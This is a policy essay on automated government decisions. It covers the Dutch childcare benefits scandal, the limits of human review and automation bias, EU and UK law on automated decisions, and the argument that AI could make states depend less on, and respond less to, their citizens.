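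In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented. It found that authorities had hidden information or misled parliament, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The government resigned in January 2021, more than seven years after the tax office adopted the model, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next government. The data protection authority later said that "very little has changed" since the inquiry and that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms (Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024)).

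Elections, the press, parliament and an independent regulator did eventually work in the Netherlands, but the families had to live with their debts in the meantime.

### How much of the harm came from software?

The harshest rule in the scandal, which let the tax office demand back a whole year's benefit over a missing signature, had little to do with software. The government had been tightening its approach to benefit fraud since 2011, two years before the model arrived. If the tax office had chosen families to investigate by lottery, the rule would have ruined different families, and a smaller share of them would probably have been immigrants.

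The algorithm's risk scores also depended on human suspicion. A parent's score went up if they were on the tax office's separate blacklist of about 250,000 possible fraudsters. An anonymous tip from an angry neighbour could be enough to put someone on it, according to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*.

The courts also failed the parents. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld rulings against them. The head of the data protection authority described its judgments as "of an unprecedented seriousness", according to Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). The parents could appeal to human judges, but this did not help them while the judges upheld the tax office's rigid reading of the law.

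The scandal also complicates the argument about refusal, because the tax office had plenty of officials who could have objected, and most of them seem to have carried on. Amnesty International says that whistle-blowers were among those who raised the alarm, and that the authorities failed to act on their warnings.

The Dutch model mainly determined who would face a process that was already unjust, whereas in Australia's Robodebt scheme the faulty calculation itself created the debts. The Dutch model's role was still serious, because it turned an assumption about foreigners into a factor that could affect every application, and the public had no chance to debate it. It also allowed officials to investigate a family without knowing why.

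### Did human officials give citizens more influence?

Many people had little influence over human officials either. The Dutch officials who knew their students personally gave some women smaller grants because they could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. According to Zouridis and colleagues, the Netherlands had no independent judge for such administrative decisions until the end of the 1980s, so a student who met a prejudiced official had little chance of redress.

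In *When the State Meets the Street*, a study of frontline officials, Zacka accepts that the public often finds bureaucracies slow, unresponsive, demeaning and arbitrary. The chance to plead with a caseworker most helps people who speak the language well and know what to say. Someone who had depended on a hostile clerk might be glad to deal with a computer.

Zouridis and colleagues think that automation has made large agencies fairer and more efficient in many respects, because the biases of individual caseworkers no longer affect who gets a benefit. The childcare scandal shows that a system's designers can reintroduce prejudice and apply it to every case at once. But prejudice in software may be easier to prove. Investigators found nationality in the tax office's records and model, whereas a clerk who dislikes foreigners may leave no trace of his reasons.

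Ho, Martin and colleagues, in a paper on the American civil service, reject the choice between a dysfunctional bureaucracy and reckless automation. They blame decades in which agencies lacked the legal flexibility and technical resources to modernise. One understaffed state agency claimed that its AI "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules" and cleared a huge backlog in a month. People who had waited for months would surely welcome a quick decision, and they have little influence over a caseworker who has no time to read their file.

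### Which losses are new?

Rigid rules and unexplained refusals are as old as bureaucracy. Bovens and Zouridis point out that thinkers such as Max Weber and Friedrich Hayek feared the power of faceless officials long before computers, and that states spent much of the twentieth century building legal protections against it. Most of these protections assume that an official made the decision and can be asked for his reasons, but when a decision is automated there may be no such official.

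Software that learns its own rules can be harder to check than Colorado's. When Colorado's programmers misread the law, investigators could look up the rule and compare it with the statute. If a system has learned from data who qualifies for benefits, there may be no written rule to compare, and the designers may not know what policy their agency is applying.

Governments can avoid some of these losses by requiring an audit trail and publishing the decision rules, as Bovens and Zouridis proposed in 2002. Such openness would have let Dutch parents see that nationality counted against them. It would not replace caseworkers who can refuse to take part or warn the public. Bovens and Zouridis also recommended hardship clauses, which allow exceptions when the normal rule would be unjust. These clauses help only if the agency still employs people with the time and authority to use them.

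## Does human review keep automated decisions under human control?

Governments usually answer worries about automated decisions by promising human review, meaning that a person checks the software's recommendations or decisions and can change them. This seems to combine the speed of software with the judgement of the caseworkers it replaced. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human review. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement. These documents rarely cite evidence that people can provide the oversight they call for.

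*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and one "over the loop" sets the system's goals and checks its overall results. In a housing benefit office, these might be a clerk who signs every refusal, a supervisor who watches for alerts, and a manager who reads the monthly error rate. Only the clerk would see an applicant's file before the refusal goes out.

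These roles suit software that gives a person a single result to judge. An AI agent might instead ask for a payslip, reject it, send a reminder and close the case. A clerk who sees only the closed case can't easily tell that the agent was wrong to reject the payslip.

### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers are most useful when they have information the software lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff who screened calls about possible child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had the caller's account and the family's records, which gave them grounds to doubt the score. By contrast, the Dutch officials who investigated parents over childcare benefits could not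 see why the model had flagged them.

Reviewers also need time. Earlier research cited in the Allegheny study suggests that people rely more on software when they are in a hurry or the task is complex. In ten minutes, a reviewer can read an application form and a payslip, but she probably can't reach an employer who is out at lunch.

A competent reviewer must be able to decide the case without the software. This is hard even for experienced staff, such as the American caseworkers described by Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) in *LLMs in social services*, who often help clients with a dozen or more complicated programmes. Automation can also erode the skills reviewers need. Many of today's reviewers used to decide claims themselves, but their successors may never have done so. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, warn that a government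 that has lost its human expertise will find it hard to take the work back from AI.

Reviewers need the authority to overrule the software without being punished for it. A reviewer who approves a wrong refusal can blame the software, but if she overturns a refusal and the applicant turns out to be a fraudster, the blame is hers alone. Agreeing is therefore safer for her, whatever she thinks of the case. Research suggests that people check software more carefully when they have to answer for their decisions, but an agency would have to hold reviewers responsible for approving wrong refusals as well as for overturning correct ones.

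Managers can also use reviewers as scapegoats. After face recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the technology companies blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators. Green argues that the chief and the companies deserved more of the blame, because they had chosen to use an unreliable system.

### Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

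Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An official may follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. Green concludes from a large body of research that training reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explanations of how the software reached its result don't reliably help, and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. In early trials of live face recognition in London, officers judged three times as many matches to be correct as actually were.

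People also reject good advice, as many American judges did when bail scores favoured release. Even careful reviewers can therefore make good software worse. Suppose a program decides a million cases and gets 2 per cent, or 20,000, wrong. Reviewers catch 60 per cent of these errors, but also wrongly change 3 per cent of the correct decisions:

errors after review = 20,000 − 12,000 + 29,400 = 37,400

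These reviewers would do more good than harm only if they changed fewer than about 1.2 per cent of the correct decisions. If the program had got 20 per cent of cases wrong, the same reviewers would have cut the errors from 200,000 to 104,000. This kind of review is most useful when the software is poor, but governments would do better not to use poor software.

Not every experiment finds automation bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. This comparison doesn't show whether they were good at spotting wrong predictions.

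The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It is a serious problem for human review because reviewers will tend to let through errors that match their own prejudices.

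The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and did not find selective adherence. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials can learn to avoid selective adherence, but nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports a larger test of oversight from the European Commission's research centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 staff in banking and human resources in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone (460 people), with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality (474), or with a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men (477). They told those with the generic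 AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference. Gaudeul and colleagues report that people followed the AI's advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not it was biased. Each choice had only two options, so someone who ignored the AI and picked at random would have agreed with it about half the time. The main problem was therefore that people rejected biased advice no more often than unbiased advice, rather than that they obeyed the AI blindly.

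Reviewers also overrode the fair AI in ways that suited their own preferences. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, as German and Italian reviewers tended to prefer applicants from their own country. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

Participants in the experiment had a reason to follow biased advice, because they earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, and the generic AI was somewhat more accurate than the fair one (about 91 per cent against 85, though the researchers did not check this on separate data). In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Reviewers in a benefits office with savings targets might have a similar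 incentive. The experiment used simple models in 2023, but a more capable AI wouldn't by itself make reviewers better at noticing discrimination.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters, is more encouraging. The candidates an AI recommended scored at most 0.699 on a measure of gender fairness, where higher is fairer. After recruiters chose among those recommendations, the score was 0.791, close to the 0.813 they achieved when they searched without the AI. Human review therefore removed most of the difference. However, these recruiters could pick the best candidates from a list, while an official reviewing a refused claim sees only that claim.

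Newer AI can make officials more accurate even if they are poor at checking it. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports a randomized trial in which a chatbot built on a language model improved American caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40 per cent, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. The trial had 125 caseworkers, according to Nava, the company that built the chatbot. In a separate 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time.

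Better answers aren't evidence of effective oversight, however. Suppose a caseworker can answer 50 of 100 questions correctly by herself and a chatbot can answer 90. If she copies everything it writes, her score rises to 90 although she has checked nothing. To find out whether she can oversee the chatbot, we would have to count how many of its ten wrong answers she corrected.

A tool needs to be tested even if the officials who use it like it. In a randomized trial published in 2026, examiners used an AI system to help establish the facts of real past cases. They rated it highly, but it improved neither the quality nor the efficiency of their work.

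### What would it cost to review a million decisions?

If staff spend 10 minutes reviewing each of a million automated decisions, the review takes about 167,000 hours, which is the work of 98 full-time staff at 1,700 hours a year. If officials used to spend 30 minutes on each case, the agency needed about 294 people before automation, and automation with full review saves 196 posts. If they used to spend 15 minutes, the agency needed 147 people and saves only 49 posts. Reviewing every decision therefore removes much of the staff saving from automation.

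An agency can protect its savings by giving reviewers one minute per case, so that it needs only about ten of them. It could still claim that a person approved every decision, but the reviewers would barely have time to read each applicant's name and the software's result.

Reviewing a random sample is more honest and often more useful. One person can review a 1 per cent sample in about a year. If 2 per cent of the million decisions are wrong, the sample will contain about 200 of the 20,000 errors, enough to estimate the overall error rate at between 1.7 and 2.3 per cent. If many of the 200 have a common cause, such as a type of payslip that the software misreads, the agency can look for the same mistake in the other 990,000 cases. Otherwise, the review will not help the other 19,800 people whose cases were decided wrongly.

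Random samples are bad at finding rare problems. If an agency's software mishandles the claims of 300 people whose records burned in a fire, a 1 percent sample of all claims will contain about three of them, and reviewers may take these for isolated mistakes. The agency could review a larger share of refusals and of claims from small groups.

Automation bias can also make a sample understate the error rate, because reviewers who miss half the errors will report half the true rate. To avoid this, the agency can have reviewers decide sampled cases before they see the software's answer. Green cites experiments in which making a preliminary decision first improved people's use of algorithms. Deciding a case this way takes longer than checking a finished decision, but the extra time is manageable for a small sample.

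Review on request is the other common compromise. Twelve of the laws and bills that Green examined give people the right to have a human review a fully automated decision. The applicant can give the reviewer new information, such as a hospital letter that was not in her file. Review on request is also inexpensive because most people never ask for it.

Many people who should ask for a review don't know that they can, or can't manage the paperwork. If the software wrongly refuses payments to 20,000 people and one in ten asks for a review, at least 18,000 wrong refusals will stand. Anyone who does ask may have to live without the money until the review is finished, unless the agency keeps paying. People who have wrongly received too much have little reason to complain, so the agency learns mostly about errors that leave people with too little. A sensible agency would review a random sample of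 decisions to find errors that nobody reports, and would also review decisions on request, because the people affected can supply facts missing from its records.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, people can at least demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The third exception matters most for governments, because it lets a parliament authorise an agency to decide cases without a human reviewer.

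Read literally, the word "solely" lets an agency avoid Article 22 by having an official click "approve". European data protection authorities have tried to close this gap with guidance that human involvement must be more than token. They say reviewers should have the authority and competence to change a decision and should consider all the relevant information. Under some guidance, decisions should count as solely automated if officials hardly ever disagree with the software. Green objects that more frequent disagreement won't make a flawed algorithm safe, because people tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse.

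The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, a person refused a loan might be unable to get an explanation, because the scoring company could say it had made no decision and the bank couldn't explain the score.

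Article 22 binds public bodies too, so a benefits office that almost always follows a contractor's fraud score could be in much the same position as the bank. The ruling gives no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. Having a reviewer who approves everything is now a weaker defence, but someone still has to discover this and bring a case.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many systems used in benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the agencies that use such systems to appoint reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

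This covers most of what a reviewer needs, except guaranteed time. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or generally requires a person to examine each decision. An agency could appoint a well-trained official with an override button, give her 400 cases a day, and argue that it had complied. A court might find this oversight ineffective, but it would first need evidence of how she worked.

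A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can waive it for the police and border authorities, who are the most likely users of these systems.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that reviewers under Article 14 of the EU AI Act have to protect fundamental rights as well as check accuracy. A developer may certify that its software meets a statistical definition of fairness, but a reviewer has to consider discrimination law, which depends more on context. Two reasonable reviewers can disagree about what is fair, so there may be no correct answer to compare a reviewer's decision with. This makes it hard to prove that a reviewer who agreed with the software was biased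 towards it.

Article 14 was due to apply to these systems from August 2026. In July 2026 the EU's Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until then, people in the EU must rely mainly on Article 22 and on national law when an agency automates a decision about them.

### What British law requires

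Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but later replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so an official who only clicks "approve" should not count. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can issue regulations defining what does and doesn't count.

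But the Act also now lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone, as long as they tell the people affected and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The police can sometimes leave out these safeguards, for example to avoid harming an investigation, if a person reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

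A British agency can benefit from a human reviewer even if she reviews decisions in name only. If the agency can present her involvement as meaningful, it doesn't have to offer the special safeguards that apply to solely automated decisions. The person affected would struggle to challenge this because he can't see how long she spent on his file.

### An official's control and citizens' influence

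Even perfect review may do little to increase citizens' influence. Suppose a government that wants to spend less on disability benefits has a skilled reviewer spend an hour on each case, correcting the software whenever it departs from the ministry's strict guidance. The ministry would have excellent control over its decisions, but claimants would have no more say over the guidance than before.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out two tests of human control. The system's behaviour should respond to human reasons, and it should be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. The disability office passes both, but its system responds to the ministry's reasons, and the responsible person is an official whom claimants didn't choose. Wuttke and colleagues describe the public as the ultimate "principal", the party on whose behalf the government delegates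 work to AI. On that view, it matters whether the public, as well as officials, can understand, challenge and reverse what the government has delegated.

Conversely, citizens can have influence without a reviewer. If a town council debates and publishes its parking rules, drivers can still appeal easily or vote the council out even when a machine issues every fine. A reviewer adds to their influence if she listens to people, makes exceptions for them or exposes an unlawful policy. The number of reviewers matters for exposing such policies, because an agency that replaces 294 caseworkers with one person who checks a sample has far fewer people who might refuse to take part.

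Human review can also falsely reassure the public. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because courts have no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, since it can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. A defender of the ruling could reply that a score can be one factor among many without deciding the sentence. But experiments suggest that people give more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises, often without noticing.

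Green would require an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency could use the algorithm only after democratic review and approval. If officials trusted an algorithm so little that they expected to override it constantly, they would have to improve it or give it up.

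This would give citizens a say over the system itself, which reviewers of individual cases cannot offer. But approval takes time and may delay a better system, and few residents will read a technical report on benefits software. A majority may also approve a system that treats a minority harshly, as Dutch politicians did when they voted for strict rules on benefit fraud. If the agency retrains its model every few months, the public may have approved a version that is no longer in use, unless major changes also require approval.

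## Would a state that needs its citizens less still serve them?

Green's proposal to let the public approve or reject an algorithm works only if the government has reasons to listen to the public. Elections are one reason, and the government's need for people's money, work and cooperation is another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove the second reason even if elections continue.

### The argument from dependence

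Their argument about the state comes down to four premises:

1. States serve people partly because they need people's taxes, labour, military service and willing compliance.
2. AI will reduce how much states need these things.
3. A state that needs people less has less reason to respond to them, and loses less by ignoring them.
4. Elections and courts will not fully make up for this.

If all four are true, governments will respond less and less to their citizens even where people still vote.

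The idea that rulers listen to people they need is much older than AI. Historians of early modern England and France have argued that people began to demand representation when kings tried to raise taxes. In 1988 the political scientist Margaret Levi pointed out that even tax collection depends on widespread voluntary compliance, not constant force. Two years later the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states' reliance on their people did much to make institutions more inclusive. Kulveit and colleagues add that relying on citizens can change autocracies too. South Korea and Taiwan had to educate their people to compete economically, and both became democracies about two generations later.

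The third premise draws on research on rentier states, which rely on income such as oil rents instead of taxes on their citizens' work. Giacomo Luciani argued in a 1987 book he edited with Hazem Beblawi that governments with enough oil money tax people little or not at all, and that people who pay little tax are less likely to demand a say. Drago and Laine (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*. They expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to lose the incentive to invest in people.

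Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be safe and prosperous but have less and less influence over the state. In absolute disempowerment, they lose basic freedoms, or can't afford food and energy because machines have outbid them. An oil monarchy with free clinics and no elections is close to the relative kind. The four premises support only relative disempowerment. The argument for absolute disempowerment also needs a reason why the state would harm people instead of ignoring them, such as competition for land and energy.

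### A toy model of a selfish ruler

A toy model shows how the third premise could work. Its numbers are invented, and it is an illustration, not evidence about real governments. A ruler who cares only about money spends g on his citizens' schools, roads and health. He then taxes what they produce and collects k√g, where k measures how much taxable income people can generate. Because of the square root, each extra unit of spending brings in less tax than the one before. The ruler keeps:

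surplus = k√g − g

The surplus is largest when one more unit of spending brings in one more unit of tax, which means k/(2√g) = 1, so the best g is k²/4. If k is 20, the ruler spends 100, collects 200 and keeps 100. If machines take over most work and k falls to 5, he spends only 6.25, a cut of about 94 per cent, although citizens are still a quarter as productive as before. This supports the third premise, because a ruler who gains less from his citizens spends less on them.

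Suppose k stays at 20 and the ruler also receives 800 from machines, regardless of what he spends on citizens. His best level of spending, g, is still 100, because an extra unit of spending brings in as much tax as before. Machine income alone therefore gives him no reason to close a school, and he does so only if people's own work becomes less valuable to him.

But the machine income does weaken a tax strike. If citizens refuse to pay, a ruler whose only income is 200 in taxes loses all his revenue, while a ruler with 800 from machines and 200 from citizens loses 20 per cent. This supports the other half of the third premise, that a ruler with machine income loses less by ignoring people, but it needs an extra assumption. Both rulers lose 200, so if they cared only about money, both would give up the same amount to end the strike. The difference matters if a ruler needs a minimum income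 to stay in power. If his soldiers cost 80, the first ruler can't pay them during a strike and the second can.

The model assumes the first two premises, so it can't support them. It doesn't bear on the fourth, because nobody can vote its ruler out. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 10 Government as economic actor* extends a similar model to governments that face other political constraints, including elections.

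### Does oil make governments less democratic?

Oil states are the closest thing to a real test of the third premise. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared the democracy scores of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, on a scale from 0 to 10, with their fuel exports as a share of the economy five years earlier. It adjusted for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and earlier democracy scores. Each additional percentage point of fuel exports went with a score about 0.035 points lower, or about 1.6 points lower for Kuwait, where fuel exports were 46 per cent of the economy.

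Ross tested three explanations and found at least limited support for each. Oil money may let governments buy off the public with low taxes and patronage. It may also pay for larger security forces, or make a country rich without the education and skilled jobs that tend to produce demands for democracy. Only the first explanation closely matches Luciani's argument about tax. If oil hinders democracy mainly by funding security forces, the lesson for AI is about repression, and it would apply even to a state that taxed its citizens heavily.

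Case studies of taxation also disagree. When Jordan's income from foreign aid and workers abroad fell in the 1980s, its people pressed harder for representation, according to research that Ross cites. But he also cites John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but not democracy, and saw little evidence that taxes there had ever led to demands for accountable government.

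Ross also reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. His main result may therefore partly reflect other lasting differences between oil states and the rest.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo concluded from data going back to 1800 that there was no resource curse. Andersen and Ross reanalysed those data in *The big oil change* (2014). They concede that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but find a pronounced curse from about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies used to take most of the profit from oil in developing countries, and governments captured it only after the upheavals of the 1970s. Ross was defending his own thesis, but the explanation fits the dependence argument well, because oil can make a ruler less dependent on taxpayers only once the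 government receives the money.

The opposite change, a decline in oil production, provides a better test. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries after their production peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. After 15 years, the countries' democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the general trend, and those of larger producers by about 20. But a government that loses its oil money both needs more tax and can afford fewer police, and the result doesn't show which of these changes gave people more influence.

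Other countries have had both resource wealth and democracy. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner point to the United States and Canada, which stayed democratic while resource revenues helped them industrialise, and to Venezuela, where oil arguably paid for decades of democracy. They suggest that the resource curse may exist only at certain times or in certain places.

### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

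Norway had been a stable democracy for more than half a century when it found oil, and it remained one. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine credit its strong institutions and contrast it with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has vast mineral wealth and widespread extreme poverty. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove anything. The objection is fair. Norway is also an incomplete test because oil provides only about 30 per cent of the state's revenue, by Drago and Laine's figures, and much of the rest comes from people who work. Its example shows that a strong democracy can survive a large income from oil, but whether one could survive hardly needing its workers is still untested.

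Living conditions differ widely among oil-rich autocracies. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person per year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the wealth, they fell only from 263 to 109.

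These figures contradict *Position* (2026), which uses the rentier argument to call for early taxes on AI and lists Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Omanis have had little say in how their country is run, but their government has plainly served them in some ways. Oman is therefore evidence that relative disempowerment can occur without leading to absolute disempowerment.

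Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could spot threats early and might have autonomous weapons. Their doubt is reasonable, since Chinese cities with police face recognition have already had less unrest than their conditions would otherwise have produced. A ruler who no longer fears revolt could still choose to be generous, but could also later decide to stop.

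### Will AI free governments from taxing workers?

The second premise is a forecast, and the evidence on tax is against it in the near term. In 2022, company taxes provided only 11.5 per cent of the average OECD government's revenue, according to Drago and Laine. AI could raise that share, but a state does not automatically receive new income from AI in the way it receives income from oil wells it owns.

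*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the effects of automation moving income from workers to capital in the European Union, where capital is taxed less than labor. Tax receipts rise because the economy grows, but they rise by less than output, so public services become harder to fund even if their share of the economy stays the same. If wages bring in 40 cents of tax per euro and profits 20, for example, the treasury loses 20 cents for each euro that moves from wages to profits. A government in this position still relies heavily on its remaining workers for tax revenue.

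Many governments would also struggle to tax the profits from AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) considers a country that gets its AI from a foreign company. The country can tax the robots and data centres because they stay where they are, but most of the lasting profit comes from intellectual property, which the company can assign to whichever country it likes. A levy on AI services captures part of that profit, which a tax on robots misses. In the simulation, inequality was lowest when the government paid the revenue directly to its citizens.

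Governments can change their tax laws, so this does not permanently refute the second premise. But it suggests that the effects will differ greatly between countries. A state that is home to the leading AI companies could resemble an oil exporter, while one that rents its AI from abroad could lose its old tax base without gaining a new one. The second state would have strong reason to listen to its citizens but less money to spend on them.

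*Position* urges legislators to pass a "token tax" on AI before governments lose their incentive to look after people. But a government that relied on AI taxes for revenue would need its citizens less, which is the danger described in the dependence argument. The tax would protect citizens only if the law also guaranteed them the money or a say over it.

The example of oil states may understate the danger, because states need more than taxes. An oil monarchy still needs people to staff its army, police and ministries, and those people can refuse orders. If AI did this work, a government could lose much of its practical need for people even while it still depended on them for money.

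### Do elections bind a government that doesn't need its voters?

An obvious objection to the fourth premise is that politicians in a democracy need votes whether or not the voters are useful. The state can expect little further income tax from most pensioners, for example, and in the toy model a person with a k of zero would get nothing. Yet real democracies spend heavily on pensions, and a minister who tried to abolish them would soon be out of office. This may be partly because the state needs pensioners' working children and other workers who expect to retire themselves, but pensioners' votes surely matter as well.

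Suppose that voters in the toy model remove any ruler who spends less than 60 on them. When k falls to 5, the ruler can't cut spending to 6.25 without losing office. Spending 60 brings in only about 39 in tax, so he can't keep it up for long without another income. With 800 from machines, he can easily afford it. As long as voters can remove a ruler who spends too little on them, machine income helps pay for public services, much as oil income does in Norway.

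Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain existing ones, until neither they nor the voters could judge the decisions they nominally made. A government that needed people less would also lose less by weakening their rights. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) adds that free and fair elections already coexist with great inequalities of power. It describes an age of "No taxation *and* super-representation", in which those with the most political influence often don't pay their fair share of tax.

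If people who pay little tax can have great influence, then influence can't depend simply on paying tax. A defender of the dependence argument could answer that governments also depend on the very rich for investment and technology. This is plausible, but the argument becomes hard to refute if every kind of influence counts as a sign that the state must need something.

*Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding* (2024) examined twelve countries where democracy had weakened. In many of them, governments' failure to deliver economic benefits explained little of the decline, so a state that used AI to provide excellent services might still see its democracy weaken. None of these governments had replaced its workers with machines, so elected leaders undermined democracy while they still needed people's taxes and labour. That need is therefore at best a weak protection.

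States may also need information from voters that machines can't easily supply. RadicalxChange's *Between Abundance and Scarcity* argues that citizens provide irreplaceable information when they vote, whereas even a benevolent dictator can only guess what his subjects want. AI might improve those guesses by analysing what people write and buy. A ruler who doesn't want to serve people also has little use for the information beyond what he needs to avoid a revolt.

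### Who would own the machines?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an informal but detailed critique, accepts that people might stop earning wages but argues that humans would still own the machines and receive the income from them. Even if AI systems earned money themselves, governments could tax that income at more than 50 per cent and give the revenue to people. On this view, humanity as a whole would keep its economic power, and therefore its political power.

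The same essay concedes that only a small fraction of people would own most of this capital, and that a state could lose its incentive to put its citizens first. It rejects the further claim that everybody would lose power, including presidents and the heads of AI companies. Its author guesses that all humans losing power while AI does what its users want is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what its users want. This is a serious objection to the prediction that humanity will lose control. But it offers little reassurance to a nurse or a bus driver who can no longer influence the government, because power would still have passed to somebody else.

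Governments could spread ownership more widely, or tax the owners and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues warn that sharing the proceeds could make citizens more dependent on the state. A government that relies on taxes from people's work needs them to be productive and cooperative, whereas paying them gives it power over them.

How much of a hold the state has over people through their income depends on how they receive it. A minister can punish a protester by stopping her income if she lives on a monthly payment that the government can suspend, but this is harder if every adult owns shares in an AI fund and the courts protect that property. Even protected shares don't guarantee lasting influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who owned a great deal of property at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

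### Could AI strengthen citizens as well?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that everybody could have an AI that represents their political interests. Such an AI could read a 900-page bill overnight, tell a tenant which clause affects her and draft her objection. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend developing AI delegates of this kind. If the delegates worked, complex laws would be less of a barrier to participation, but a government with nothing to lose by ignoring objections would still have little reason to act on them, however numerous and well argued they were. The delegates are likely to help most where elections and courts still work.

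AI might also weaken governments directly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) describes a future United States in which AI-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts, tax revenue falls as income shifts from labour to capital, and neighbourhoods buy their own drones and face recognition. The scenario is speculative, and some of its early dates have already arrived. Contrary to the usual fear, the state becomes too weak to dominate anyone, but that would not make it serve its citizens better. Private companies take over security and other public services, so people's influence depends on what they can pay, and few people without private protection travel outside the secure zones.

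The critics are also optimistic because the change would be slow, so people could watch it happen and respond, with help from better AI than exists now. But they would have to respond through the same elections, courts and protests that would weaken if the argument is right, so the slow pace would help only if people acted while those still worked. Dutch institutions took years to stop the childcare benefits scandal, even though the state still depended on its citizens.

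### What would count for or against the argument?

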